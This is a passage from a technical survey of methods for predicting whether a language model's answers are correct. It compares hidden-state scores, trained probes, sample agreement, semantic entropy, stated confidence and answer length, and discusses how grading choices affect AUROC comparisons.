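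Yu and colleagues' own method does much better on these questions, and it uses token probabilities. It cuts the chain of thought after each step, prompts the model for an answer, and records the probability of the option the model eventually chose. An average of these probabilities, weighted towards later steps, had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method requires a fixed list of options and one extra pass through the network per step, but its results are further evidence that averaging over every token loses information.

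*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to reasoning models. On GSM8K, CoE had a lower AUROC than maximum probability for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (0.565 against 0.742) but a higher one for Qwen3-4B-Thinking (0.729 against 0.651). CoE therefore has no reliable advantage on reasoning models. All three retests come from papers that propose a competing method, so the researchers had little reason to optimise CoE.

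### The analogy with human thinking

Wang and colleagues motivate CoE with the two-system account of human thought, in which fast intuition (System 1) leads directly to an answer and slow deliberation (System 2) takes a longer route. They associate right answers with deliberation, treat the sequence of hidden states as the model's "latent thinking path", and expect the paths of right and wrong answers to differ.

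For Qwen2-7B, right answers did have longer normalised paths and smaller normalised angles on average in all four subjects. But the AUROCs show that the distributions of right and wrong answers overlap, although Wang and colleagues write that they "do not overlap". On knowledge questions, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.631 for this model, which corresponds to an overlap of about 80% under the equal-variance normal model.

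A correlation between path length and correctness is also weak evidence for the analogy. People take more time when they deliberate, but every token passes through the same number of layers, and a longer path between layers doesn't mean more computation. A written chain of thought is closer to deliberation, but CoE discards the order of its tokens by averaging over them before measuring any path.

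The analogy doesn't clearly predict the direction of the effect either. Wang and colleagues interpret longer paths as deliberation and larger angles as instability, but larger angles could just as easily be interpreted as careful exploration. Jiang and colleagues measured movement from token to token instead of layer to layer and described nearly the opposite pattern: the paths of right answers progress directly, while those of wrong answers turn back and forth in what they call "hesitation loops". Both findings can be true because they concern different paths, but they can't both support a general rule that correct thinking is more roundabout.

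Question difficulty is another problem. Hard questions produce more wrong answers, but they should also have longer paths if deliberation lengthens the path. Wang and colleagues scored one answer per question, so their results can't separate the two effects. A better test would sample several answers to each question and check whether the right ones have longer paths.

They also suggest that CoE works best on mathematics because objective problems leave less room for subjective feelings and biases. But the token-level baselines, which don't measure a path, also did best on mathematics.

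### Circe

In each layer of these models, attention collects information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both add their output to the hidden state, so CoE measures only their combined effect. Miao and colleagues designed Circe to measure how attention and the feed-forward network interact, and to combine that measurement with two existing kinds of score.

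The new part, component interaction consistency, compares the feed-forward output with and without the attention update from the same layer. If h is the hidden state entering layer l, a_l the attention update and F_l the feed-forward network, the change is

Δm_l = F_l(h + a_l) − F_l(h)

Circe averages the attention update a_l and the feed-forward change Δm_l over the answer's tokens. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the attention update at each layer and the feed-forward change one to four layers later, and averages the results. For example, if an attention update points along (1, 0) and a later change along (3, 4), their similarity is 0.6. Miao and colleagues interpret high alignment as coherent processing. They relate the score mathematically to a linear approximation of the feed-forward network, but don't show why alignment should make an answer correct.

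The second part, representation geometry, is essentially CoE-R. The third is a confidence between 0 and 1 computed from the mean negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens. Circe maps the first two parts to the range 0 to 1 with the increasing function b(z) = ½(1 + z / (1 + |z|)), then takes a weighted sum of all three. Miao and colleagues chose the weights for each subject using marked answers.

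| Subject | Alignment weight | Geometry weight | Likelihood weight | AUROC of Circe | AUROC of the better CoE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.774 | 0.701 |
| Reasoning | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Knowledge | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.659 | 0.590 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.699 | 0.645 |

These are averages over five models. Circe had the highest AUROC in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. Its average FPR95 was 64.2% on mathematics and 77.9% on reasoning. It also did best on geometry problems with diagrams, where it used the weights from text-only mathematics. Its AUROC on those problems was 0.713, compared with 0.659 for CoE-R.

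A part with a low weight can still change the ranking if its values vary widely, so the ablation is a better measure of each part's contribution than the weights are. It gives the AUROC for each combination of parts, averaged over the five models and six benchmarks.

| Parts used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.595 |
| Alignment | 0.659 |
| Geometry | 0.662 |
| Alignment and geometry | 0.689 |
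| Alignment and likelihood | 0.692 |
| Geometry and likelihood | 0.697 |
| All three | 0.718 |

Likelihood has the lowest AUROC of the three parts when used alone, but removing it from the combined score lowers AUROC the most, by 2.9 percentage points. Removing geometry lowers it by 2.6 points, and removing alignment by 2.1. Most of the gain over geometry alone comes from likelihood, which adds 3.6 points, while the new alignment score adds another 2.1. Token probabilities are therefore more useful in combination than we would expect from their own AUROC.

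Miao and colleagues explain this with the equal-variance normal model, in which a weaker score can improve a stronger one if the correlation between them is low enough within right answers and within wrong answers. For AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.595, the correlation must be below 0.49. If the scores were uncorrelated, their best combination would have an AUROC of about 0.708, close to the observed 0.718. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that the internal scores and likelihood detect largely different errors.

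The benefit of likelihood varies between models. Removing it costs 7.1 points for Qwen2-1.5B but only 0.7 for Qwen2-7B.

### EigenScore

EigenScore also uses hidden states, but it compares several sampled answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it generates five answers, takes one embedding for each from the middle layer, and computes

EigenScore = (1/k) log det(Σ + αI)

where k is the number of answers, Σ is the covariance matrix of their embeddings, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.001. The determinant grows as the embeddings spread out, so a high value indicates uncertainty. If all five embeddings were the same, the covariances would be zero and the score would be log 0.001, or −6.9.

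Its average AUROC over the seven models was 0.479 on mathematics, 0.519 on reasoning, 0.525 on knowledge and 0.593 on reading comprehension. On mathematics, it ranged from 0.356 for Qwen1.5-7B to 0.626 for Qwen2-7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that embeddings represent the meaning of mathematical text poorly. This would fit the low average on mathematics, since two solutions with different results can use nearly the same words. But the wide range shows that the problem also depends on the model.

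### Probes trained on facts and tested on reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared CoE with two trained methods. ITI uses linear probes trained on labelled answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. MIND trains a classifier on automatically labelled errors from Wikipedia text. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama3-8B.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | TheoremQA |
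|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 0.835 | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.484 |
| MIND | 0.745 | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.440 |
| CoE-C | 0.747 | 0.712 | 0.750 | 0.605 |

ITI did best on TruthfulQA, the data it was fitted to, and fell to chance or slightly below on the other three benchmarks. Its success on TruthfulQA did not extend to answers that Llama3-8B had generated itself. When Miao and colleagues scored those instead of the dataset's labelled candidate answers, ITI's AUROC was only 0.481.

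These results show that a probe for factual errors may not detect errors in mathematics. Neither method learned from reasoning problems with answers marked right or wrong, so hidden states may still contain the information needed to detect those errors.

### Probes trained on reasoning

Jiang and colleagues tested probes and their own trained method, TRACED, on reasoning tasks. TRACED measures how far the hidden states move from the first token to the last, divided by the number of tokens, and how sharply their path bends. It uses marked answers to choose which directions in the hidden space to measure and to fit a classifier to the two measurements. The table shows results for GSM8K and MATH, averaged over two reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models.

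| Score | Uses marked answers? | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | no | 0.587 | 83.3% |
| CoE | no | 0.641 | 84.2% |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.731 | 78.1% |
| TRACED | yes | 0.751 | 73.8% |

Across the six benchmarks in the study, a simple linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.713, clearly above CoE (0.608) and slightly below TRACED (0.742).

Some of these test sets appear to be tiny. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on MATH, six of the eight AUROCs are exact multiples of 1/64, which is what eight right and eight wrong answers would produce. With so few answers, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.15. The averages are more reliable than the individual results, but TRACED's small lead could be noise. Dividing the distance by the number of tokens also makes TRACED sensitive to answer length.

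Other studies have examined when information about correctness appears in the hidden states. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) divided long reasoning traces into chunks that each reach an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict whether that answer was correct. In a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the hidden states contained this information before the model had written the answer. The probe's calibration improved as the text approached the answer.

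A probe could achieve this just by recognising easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests that possibility in models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the comparison accounted for difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This is encouraging because the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens did no better than chance at this in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models, so a direct comparison would have to apply both methods to the same answers.

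The marks used for training can also limit a probe. A final mark shows that a chain of thought failed, but not where. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares three kinds of training data: final marks, the share of continuations from each point that reach a correct answer, and the step at which the reasoning fails. Estimating the share of correct continuations requires many extra generations, but only during training.

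### How well probes transfer between tasks

A probe trained on one reasoning task may fail on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a linear probe for each of several datasets and tested it on the others. Most of the probes failed to transfer. A linear probe measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction, and the directions of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60°). Probes transferred only when their directions were better aligned.

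*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found more overlap. It used 25 reasoning tasks and trained probes to predict whether a state in a chain of thought would go on to recover or fail, which is different from predicting whether a finished answer is correct. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 transfers from one task to another. The average AUROC for transfers between tasks of the same type was 0.71 for the Llama model and 0.67 for the Qwen model. For transfers between types, it was 0.65 and 0.62. When the Llama model's probes were transferred from arithmetic to other task types, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60. The two studies are compatible because a component shared across tasks can be large enough for a probe to beat chance but too small to make it a useful filter.

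A probe trained on one collection may also work poorly on another with the same task name. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect claims that a source text doesn't support, using one collection of both summaries and answers to questions. On a second collection, the probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for answers to questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. Anyone who uses a trained probe on a new kind of question should therefore mark a sample of the new answers and retest the probe on them.

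### What the methods cost

Wang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both timed their methods for Llama3-8B on GSM8K. The table gives the average time per answer.

| Step | Wang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 12.59 s | 3.69 s |
| Softmax | 10.32 s | 0.07 s |
| Calculating the new score | 0.001 s (CoE) | 0.67 s (Circe) |

The softmax times differ by a factor of almost 150 and the generation times by a factor of only 3.4, so faster hardware can't explain the whole gap. For an answer of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, the softmax requires roughly 26 million exponentials, which a modern graphics processor can compute in well under a second. The 10 seconds probably include something else, such as copying every distribution out of the processor's memory. If so, Wang and colleagues greatly overstate how long token-level baselines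 take, and CoE saves little time by avoiding the softmax.

The one-millisecond time for CoE also excludes the time spent extracting the hidden states. Storing all of them for a 200-token answer from this model takes about 54 megabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping a running total for each layer reduces this to about half a megabyte, so an efficient version should still need little time and memory.

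Circe adds about 18% to the generation time, mainly because it runs each feed-forward network a second time without the attention update. EigenScore needs five answers, so generation takes roughly five times the computation. A trained linear probe needs only one weighted sum per answer, but training it requires marked answers.

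## Agreement between samples, stated confidence and length

Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. Other estimators work mostly from text. They compare repeated answers, ask the model how confident it is, or count the tokens it generated. On reasoning models, these scores usually perform well above chance, and combining two of them often works much better than using either alone.

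### Counting answers and grouping them by meaning

Self-consistency takes a majority vote over K sampled answers and uses the winner's share as the confidence score. Semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings that Kuhn and colleagues proposed, also takes account of how the remaining answers are divided. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
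3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ_g p_g log p_g, where p_g is the share of answers in group g.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) sample ten answers and have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini group them. Their version counts answers, so it needs no token probabilities. A program can group numerical answers by comparing their values.

Suppose a model answers the duck-egg problem ten times. Six answers are 18, three are 26 because they don't subtract the eggs used for baking, and one is 32 because it subtracts no eggs at all. Self-consistency is 0.6, and semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90 nats.

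| Split of ten answers | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Self-consistency gives the three splits with six matching answers the same score, while entropy separates them. Self-consistency also ranks the 6, 3, 1 split as more confident than the even split, while entropy ranks it as less confident.

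Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it can't choose between the ten answers. Self-consistency could score them individually, giving 0.6 to each answer of 18 and 0.3 to each answer of 26, but this only reproduces the majority vote. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tests a form of agreement that can separate responses with the same final answer. The method restarts the model from part of a response and checks whether it reaches the same answer again. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, its average within-question AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for self-certainty.

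### Errors the model repeats

If all ten answers had been 26, self-consistency would have been 1 and semantic entropy 0, the most confident values possible. Neither score can detect an error that the model makes every time. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), which uses semantic entropy to select training examples, has to assume that the majority answer is more likely to be right when entropy is low.

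How often models repeat their errors can be estimated from results by Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*. They sampled five answers per question and tested whether the entropy of the final answers identified questions with at least one wrong answer. This test favours entropy, because two different answers can't both be right. Entropy can fail only when all five answers are wrong in the same way, provided that the grouping is perfect. If u is the share of such cases among the questions with an error, then

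AUROC = 1 − u/2

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, AUROC ranged from 0.694 to 0.839 across five models, which would put u between 32% and 61%. These are upper estimates, because failing to match two forms of the same correct answer would also lower AUROC. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, four of the five AUROCs were between 0.948 and 0.995, so repeated errors were much rarer there.

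Chaudhury and colleagues also tried to expose repeated errors by having the model rank its own five solutions several times. They expected the order to vary between rankings when the reasoning is unreliable, even if every solution ends in the same number. Adding a measure of this variation to the answer entropy raised AUROC on MATH-500 by 0.024 to 0.036. The method required four extra comparisons for every ranking, and for the two strongest models it didn't help on HotpotQA, which mainly tests retrieval of facts.

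### P(True)

P(True) is the probability of the token "True" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. Some versions use "Yes" and "No" instead of "True" and "False", and many rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. If the logits of "True" and "False" are 2 and 1, the rescaled score is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73. The method needs one answer, a short second prompt, and access to the probabilities of those two tokens.

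Results for P(True) vary widely. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. For Google's Gemini, P(True) was at chance (0.507), while the model's stated numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.812. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports much higher AUROCs for P(True) on trivia questions, 0.920 for a DeepSeek model and 0.959 for Anthropic's Sonnet. But it used only 99 questions per model, and the DeepSeek model got only nine wrong.

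Training can improve a model's judgment of its own answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the rescaled probability of "Yes" was only weakly related to correctness at first. After the models were fine-tuned for this task, the probability's AUROC was about 0.75 at every model size.

### Confidence stated as a number

A prompt can instead ask the model to end its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. With older chat models, this often worked little better than guessing. The paper on tables cites a 2024 evaluation by Miao Xiong and colleagues in which GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.627.

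Small models have the further problem of giving nearly every answer the highest score. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), only 3% to 13% of responses scored below the maximum, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. When fewer than 5% of a model's right answers score below the maximum, the threshold for 95% recall is the maximum itself, so almost all the wrong answers pass too. The scores did carry some information about difficulty, since average confidence across models was lower on harder questions (a correlation of 0.50).

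On reasoning tasks, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better in reasoning models than in chat models. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with reasoning models of the same size or family. The table gives the AUROC of each model's stated confidence. DeepSeek made R1-Distill by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning traces from a stronger model, and Skywork adds reinforcement learning to R1-Distill.

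| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | R1-Distill-32B | Skywork-32B | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 | 0.798 | 0.942 |
| LiveBench reasoning puzzles | 0.556 | 0.777 | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.908 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.719 | 0.793 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
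| FreshQA (facts) | 0.732 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.740 | 0.767 |

AUROC improves most on mathematics and puzzles, from near chance to about 0.9 in the best case, and hardly at all on SimpleQA and SuperGPQA. Part of the improvement may come from a change in which questions the models get wrong. Qwen2.5-32B solved 10% of the AIME problems and R1-Distill solved 66%, so their AUROCs are based on very different sets of right and wrong answers.

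Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't always help either. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark with two algorithms. Over ten sets of mostly knowledge questions, the average AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.569 with one algorithm and 0.559 with the other.

Podolak and Verma ran a cleaner test by varying how long one model, DeepSeek's R1-32B, reasoned about 270 questions. When the model stopped before using a set number of tokens, they appended "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens, and eventually to 0.88. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers can't explain much of the gain in AUROC.

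They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and must first explore alternative answers in writing. In support, they show that a separate model can recover similar confidence values from the chain of thought alone. The experiment establishes that reasoning makes the stated number more useful, but the conclusion goes too far. A model may hold information about correctness that it doesn't state as a number, and probes on hidden states have detected such information before a model generated any text.

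The wording of the request also matters. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared six ways of asking a model for its confidence. Three asked for a number along with the answer, and three had the model read the finished reasoning and score it. On mathematics, AUROC ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. Having the model look for hedging words in the reasoning did worst on every group of tasks. Simply asking for a confidence value did about as well as any more elaborate prompt.

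Other self-ratings may work better than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate seven things, including effort, ability and confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10 after tasks of 38 kinds. The best rating had an average AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence, depending on the type of model and the difficulty. That gain is inflated because they chose the best of the seven ratings for each model after seeing which answers were right. A low effort rating was most often the best predictor of a correct answer, and was especially useful on tasks that require reasoning.

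### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Del and colleagues tested stated confidence and self-consistency together on three reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences and the humanities. For each question, they sampled ten answers, each with a stated confidence, then repeatedly drew K of the ten to estimate what a user with K samples would see.

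With K samples, stated confidence is the average over the samples that gave the majority answer. The combined score is

½ × self-consistency + ½ × average stated confidence

If two samples both answer 18, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If one answers 18 with confidence 0.9 and the other answers 26 with confidence 0.7, the method picks one at random. If it picks 18, the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

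| Score and number of samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples beats either signal alone with eight. On mathematics, it beats a single stated confidence by 12.9 percentage points. Under the equal-variance normal model, this gain would lower FPR95 from about 80% to 59%. The gain doesn't come from better answers, because choosing at random between two conflicting answers gives the same accuracy as one sample.

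AIME has only 60 problems but makes up a third of the mathematics average. Stated confidence did unusually badly there, with an AUROC of 0.664 and a standard error of almost eight points. On the other two mathematics tasks, which have more than 1,300 questions each, the gain from one sample to two averages 7.9 points. The combined score with two samples reaches 0.816 on these two tasks, about the same as the 0.812 of stated confidence with eight samples. Without AIME, the mathematics gain is therefore smaller and closer to the 6.4 points found in the other two groups.

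The coarseness of self-consistency helps explain why the combination works. With two samples it has only two values, 0.5 and 1, so its AUROC is

½ + ½ × (share of right answers with agreement − share of wrong answers with agreement)

On GSM8K, an AUROC of 0.633 means that the second sample agreed with right answers only about 27 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. Most pairs of answers tie on agreement, and stated confidence breaks those ties. Agreement, in turn, corrects some cases where the model was confident in an answer it couldn't reproduce. Disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, which outweighs any difference in stated confidence smaller than 0.5. The method therefore ranks answers mainly by agreement and then by stated confidence. This may be why Del and colleagues found that changing the weights hardly mattered as long as neither was close to zero.

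They also report that self-consistency never overtakes stated confidence with up to eight samples, which is true of the averages but not of every task. On AIME and law, self-consistency was better at every sample size from two upwards, and on physics and engineering it was slightly better with eight. Agreement between samples was much less informative when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, even with the same total number of tokens.

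That difference may help explain why Podolak and Verma favour agreement. In their tests, semantic entropy over ten short answers had an AUROC of 0.88, while stated confidence after a similar number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. But the ten answers contained no reasoning, and the most common one was right only 37% of the time, compared with 55% for the single reasoned answer.

### Length

The length score is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, with the sign reversed so that shorter chains count as more confident. Devic and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for four reasoning models and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, their chat-model baseline. All five models have 32 billion parameters and come from the same base family. The researchers prompted each model to state a confidence between 0 and 100.

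| Model | Stated confidence | Length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

For the chat model, length is a weak signal, and adding it to stated confidence makes the result slightly worse. For the reasoning models, length is nearly as good as stated confidence, and combining the two worked best in about 110 of 120 comparisons across models, datasets and prompts.

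Training can reverse the relation between length and accuracy. On a set of unambiguous factual questions, length had an AUROC of 0.422 for the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its longer answers were more likely to be right. For two reasoning models from the same family, the AUROCs were 0.690 and 0.740, so shorter answers were more likely to be right. Using length as a confidence score for another model therefore requires checking which of the two holds for that model.

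To combine the two scores, Devic and colleagues rescale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, reverse the sign of length so that shorter answers score higher, and add the results. Suppose stated confidence averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and length averages 1,500 tokens with a standard deviation of 500. An answer with confidence 90 and 1,000 tokens scores 1 + 1 = 2. An answer with confidence 95 and 2,500 tokens scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, because its length outweighs its higher confidence. The calculation doesn't require answers to be marked right or wrong, but it needs a batch of earlier answers to set the averages and standard deviations.

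One possible explanation is a bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which divides the reward or penalty for each answer by its length. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token than short ones, which could teach models to write more when they are wrong. Devic and colleagues compared GRPO with a variant that removes this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the variant. The bias is therefore not necessary for the effect, but both gains are small compared with those in the 32-billion-parameter models. Most of those models learned from reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and may have copied the pattern from it.

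Devic and colleagues attribute the signal mainly to forking tokens such as "wait". For OpenThinker2, counting how often the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy appeared gave an AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for length in the same test. Counting only how often the model wrote "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.814 on trivia questions.

The probability of the whole sequence averaged 0.744, slightly better than either. Unlike perplexity, it depends on the sequence's length, which is a useful signal for reasoning models.

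Length may still mostly reflect how difficult a question is. Devic and colleagues checked this on 10,000 mathematics problems that a language model had sorted into difficulty levels, and length predicted correctness better than chance within each level. But problems at the same level can differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that length can separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The main experiments also stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. If some responses reached that limit without giving an answer, they were both the longest and wrong, which would make length look more predictive. All the models come from the Qwen family, and length did worse on questions that the models rarely answered correctly.

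### How uncertainty changes along an answer

An average over tokens discards their order. For example, one answer might have a mean entropy of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in its four successive quarters, while another has 0.5 in every quarter. Both average 0.5, but the slope is −0.2 per quarter for the first and 0 for the second. If entropy tends to fall over the course of right answers, the slope can separate them from wrong answers with the same average.

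Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, test this idea with five features: the mean uncertainty over the first quarter of the chain of thought, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line through all the values, and how closely the values follow that line. They compute these for three measures of uncertainty:

- the entropy of the distribution
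- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token
- the squared size of the gradient of p with respect to all the model's parameters, which is meant to show how well the training data support the token

Each measure is applied once to the next token and once to the model's eventual answer, for a total of 30 features.

A logistic regression then learns from answers marked right or wrong how to weight the features. Grünefeld and colleagues trained one for each model and dataset and tested it on answers left out of the training. The table gives AUROCs on GSM8K.

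| Model | All 30 features | Next-token entropy only | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.689 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, self-certainty averaged over the whole trace is no better than chance at predicting correctness, while five features of the entropy along the same trace reach 0.717. Token probabilities can therefore contain information about correctness that a plain average discards. But for the two reasoning models, in the last two rows, the entropy features do no better than self-certainty, which needs no marked answers.

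The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the shape. Self-certainty is a fixed formula, whereas the regression can learn each feature's direction and weight from marks. Fitting the same regression to the overall mean entropy alone would separate the effect of training from the effect of shape. The slope may also partly measure length, because the same drop in entropy gives a shallower slope per token when spread over a longer answer.

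Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. A system could use such an early signal to abandon a bad attempt before it finishes. But a chat model may need only a few hundred tokens to solve a grade-school problem, so the first 300 could cover most of the solution. The signal could also reflect how hard the question is, since each model answered each question only once. Results were weaker on ProntoQA, a set of logic questions, where Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.799 but the other four models reached only 0.519 to 0.672.

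The most consistent pattern was that uncertainty fell less in wrong answers than in right ones. *ERR+* (2026), which rewards falling entropy during training, reports the same difference in larger reasoning models, though as averaged curves rather than AUROCs. The uncertainty values followed a straight line more closely for right answers in Llama-3.1-8B, but for wrong answers in the reasoning models, so a classifier trained on one kind of model could fail on another.

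### What each method requires

| Method | Access needed | Answers per question | Marked answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | text | two or more | no |
| Semantic entropy | text, and a way to group answers | several, often five to ten | no |
| P(True) | probabilities of two tokens | one, plus a second prompt | no |
| Stated confidence | text | one | no |
| Agreement and stated confidence | text | two or more | no |
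| Length | chain of thought or its token count | one | no, except to check the direction |
| Length and stated confidence | same as length, plus the stated number | one | no, but earlier answers to set the scale |
| Uncertainty along the trace | full next-token distributions, plus gradients for all 30 features | one | yes |

Someone with access only to a model's text can ask for its stated confidence with almost no extra computation, although asking changes the prompt. Drawing a second sample roughly doubles the computation. Length could provide a second signal without that increase. Devic and colleagues used different models and questions from Del and colleagues, so their results don't show whether adding length to stated confidence would work as well as adding a second sample. Scoring the same answers with both methods would answer that question.

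## How the test itself can change the result

Which of two estimators ranks higher in a test can depend on how researchers grade the answers, which questions they pool, and what they do with unfinished responses. Any of these choices can create or hide a gap between the estimators.

### Marking rules

Exact matching works for numbers and option letters. For free-form answers, researchers usually measure an answer's similarity to a reference answer by counting shared words or by asking a language model to judge. They count the answer as right if the similarity exceeds a cut-off.

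In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the cut-off matters. They took 20 answers to each of 926 multiple-choice questions from the QASC collection and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with the correct option. They used AUROC to rank six scores computed from the model's internals. The table shows how four of them ranked at three cut-offs.

| Score | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.9 |
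|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| TokenSAR (gives more weight to important tokens) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| P(True) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 moves the probability of the whole answer from fifth place to first, although the answers and their scores stay the same. On another set of questions, a score based on contradictions between sampled answers could rank at the top or the bottom depending on the cut-off. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* also reports that marking methods disagree so much that the choice of method can inflate an estimator's results.

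Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which automatic marking was sometimes only 85% accurate, and they show cases where two judges disagree or one judge gives different verdicts on different runs. Keeping only the answers that several judges agree on makes the marks more reliable, but it may also leave out the answers that are hardest to assess.

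Marking errors do less damage if they are unrelated to the confidence score. Let ε be the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong, and δ the share marked wrong that are actually right. If the errors are random within the truly right answers and within the truly wrong ones, then

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − ε − δ) × (true AUROC − ½)

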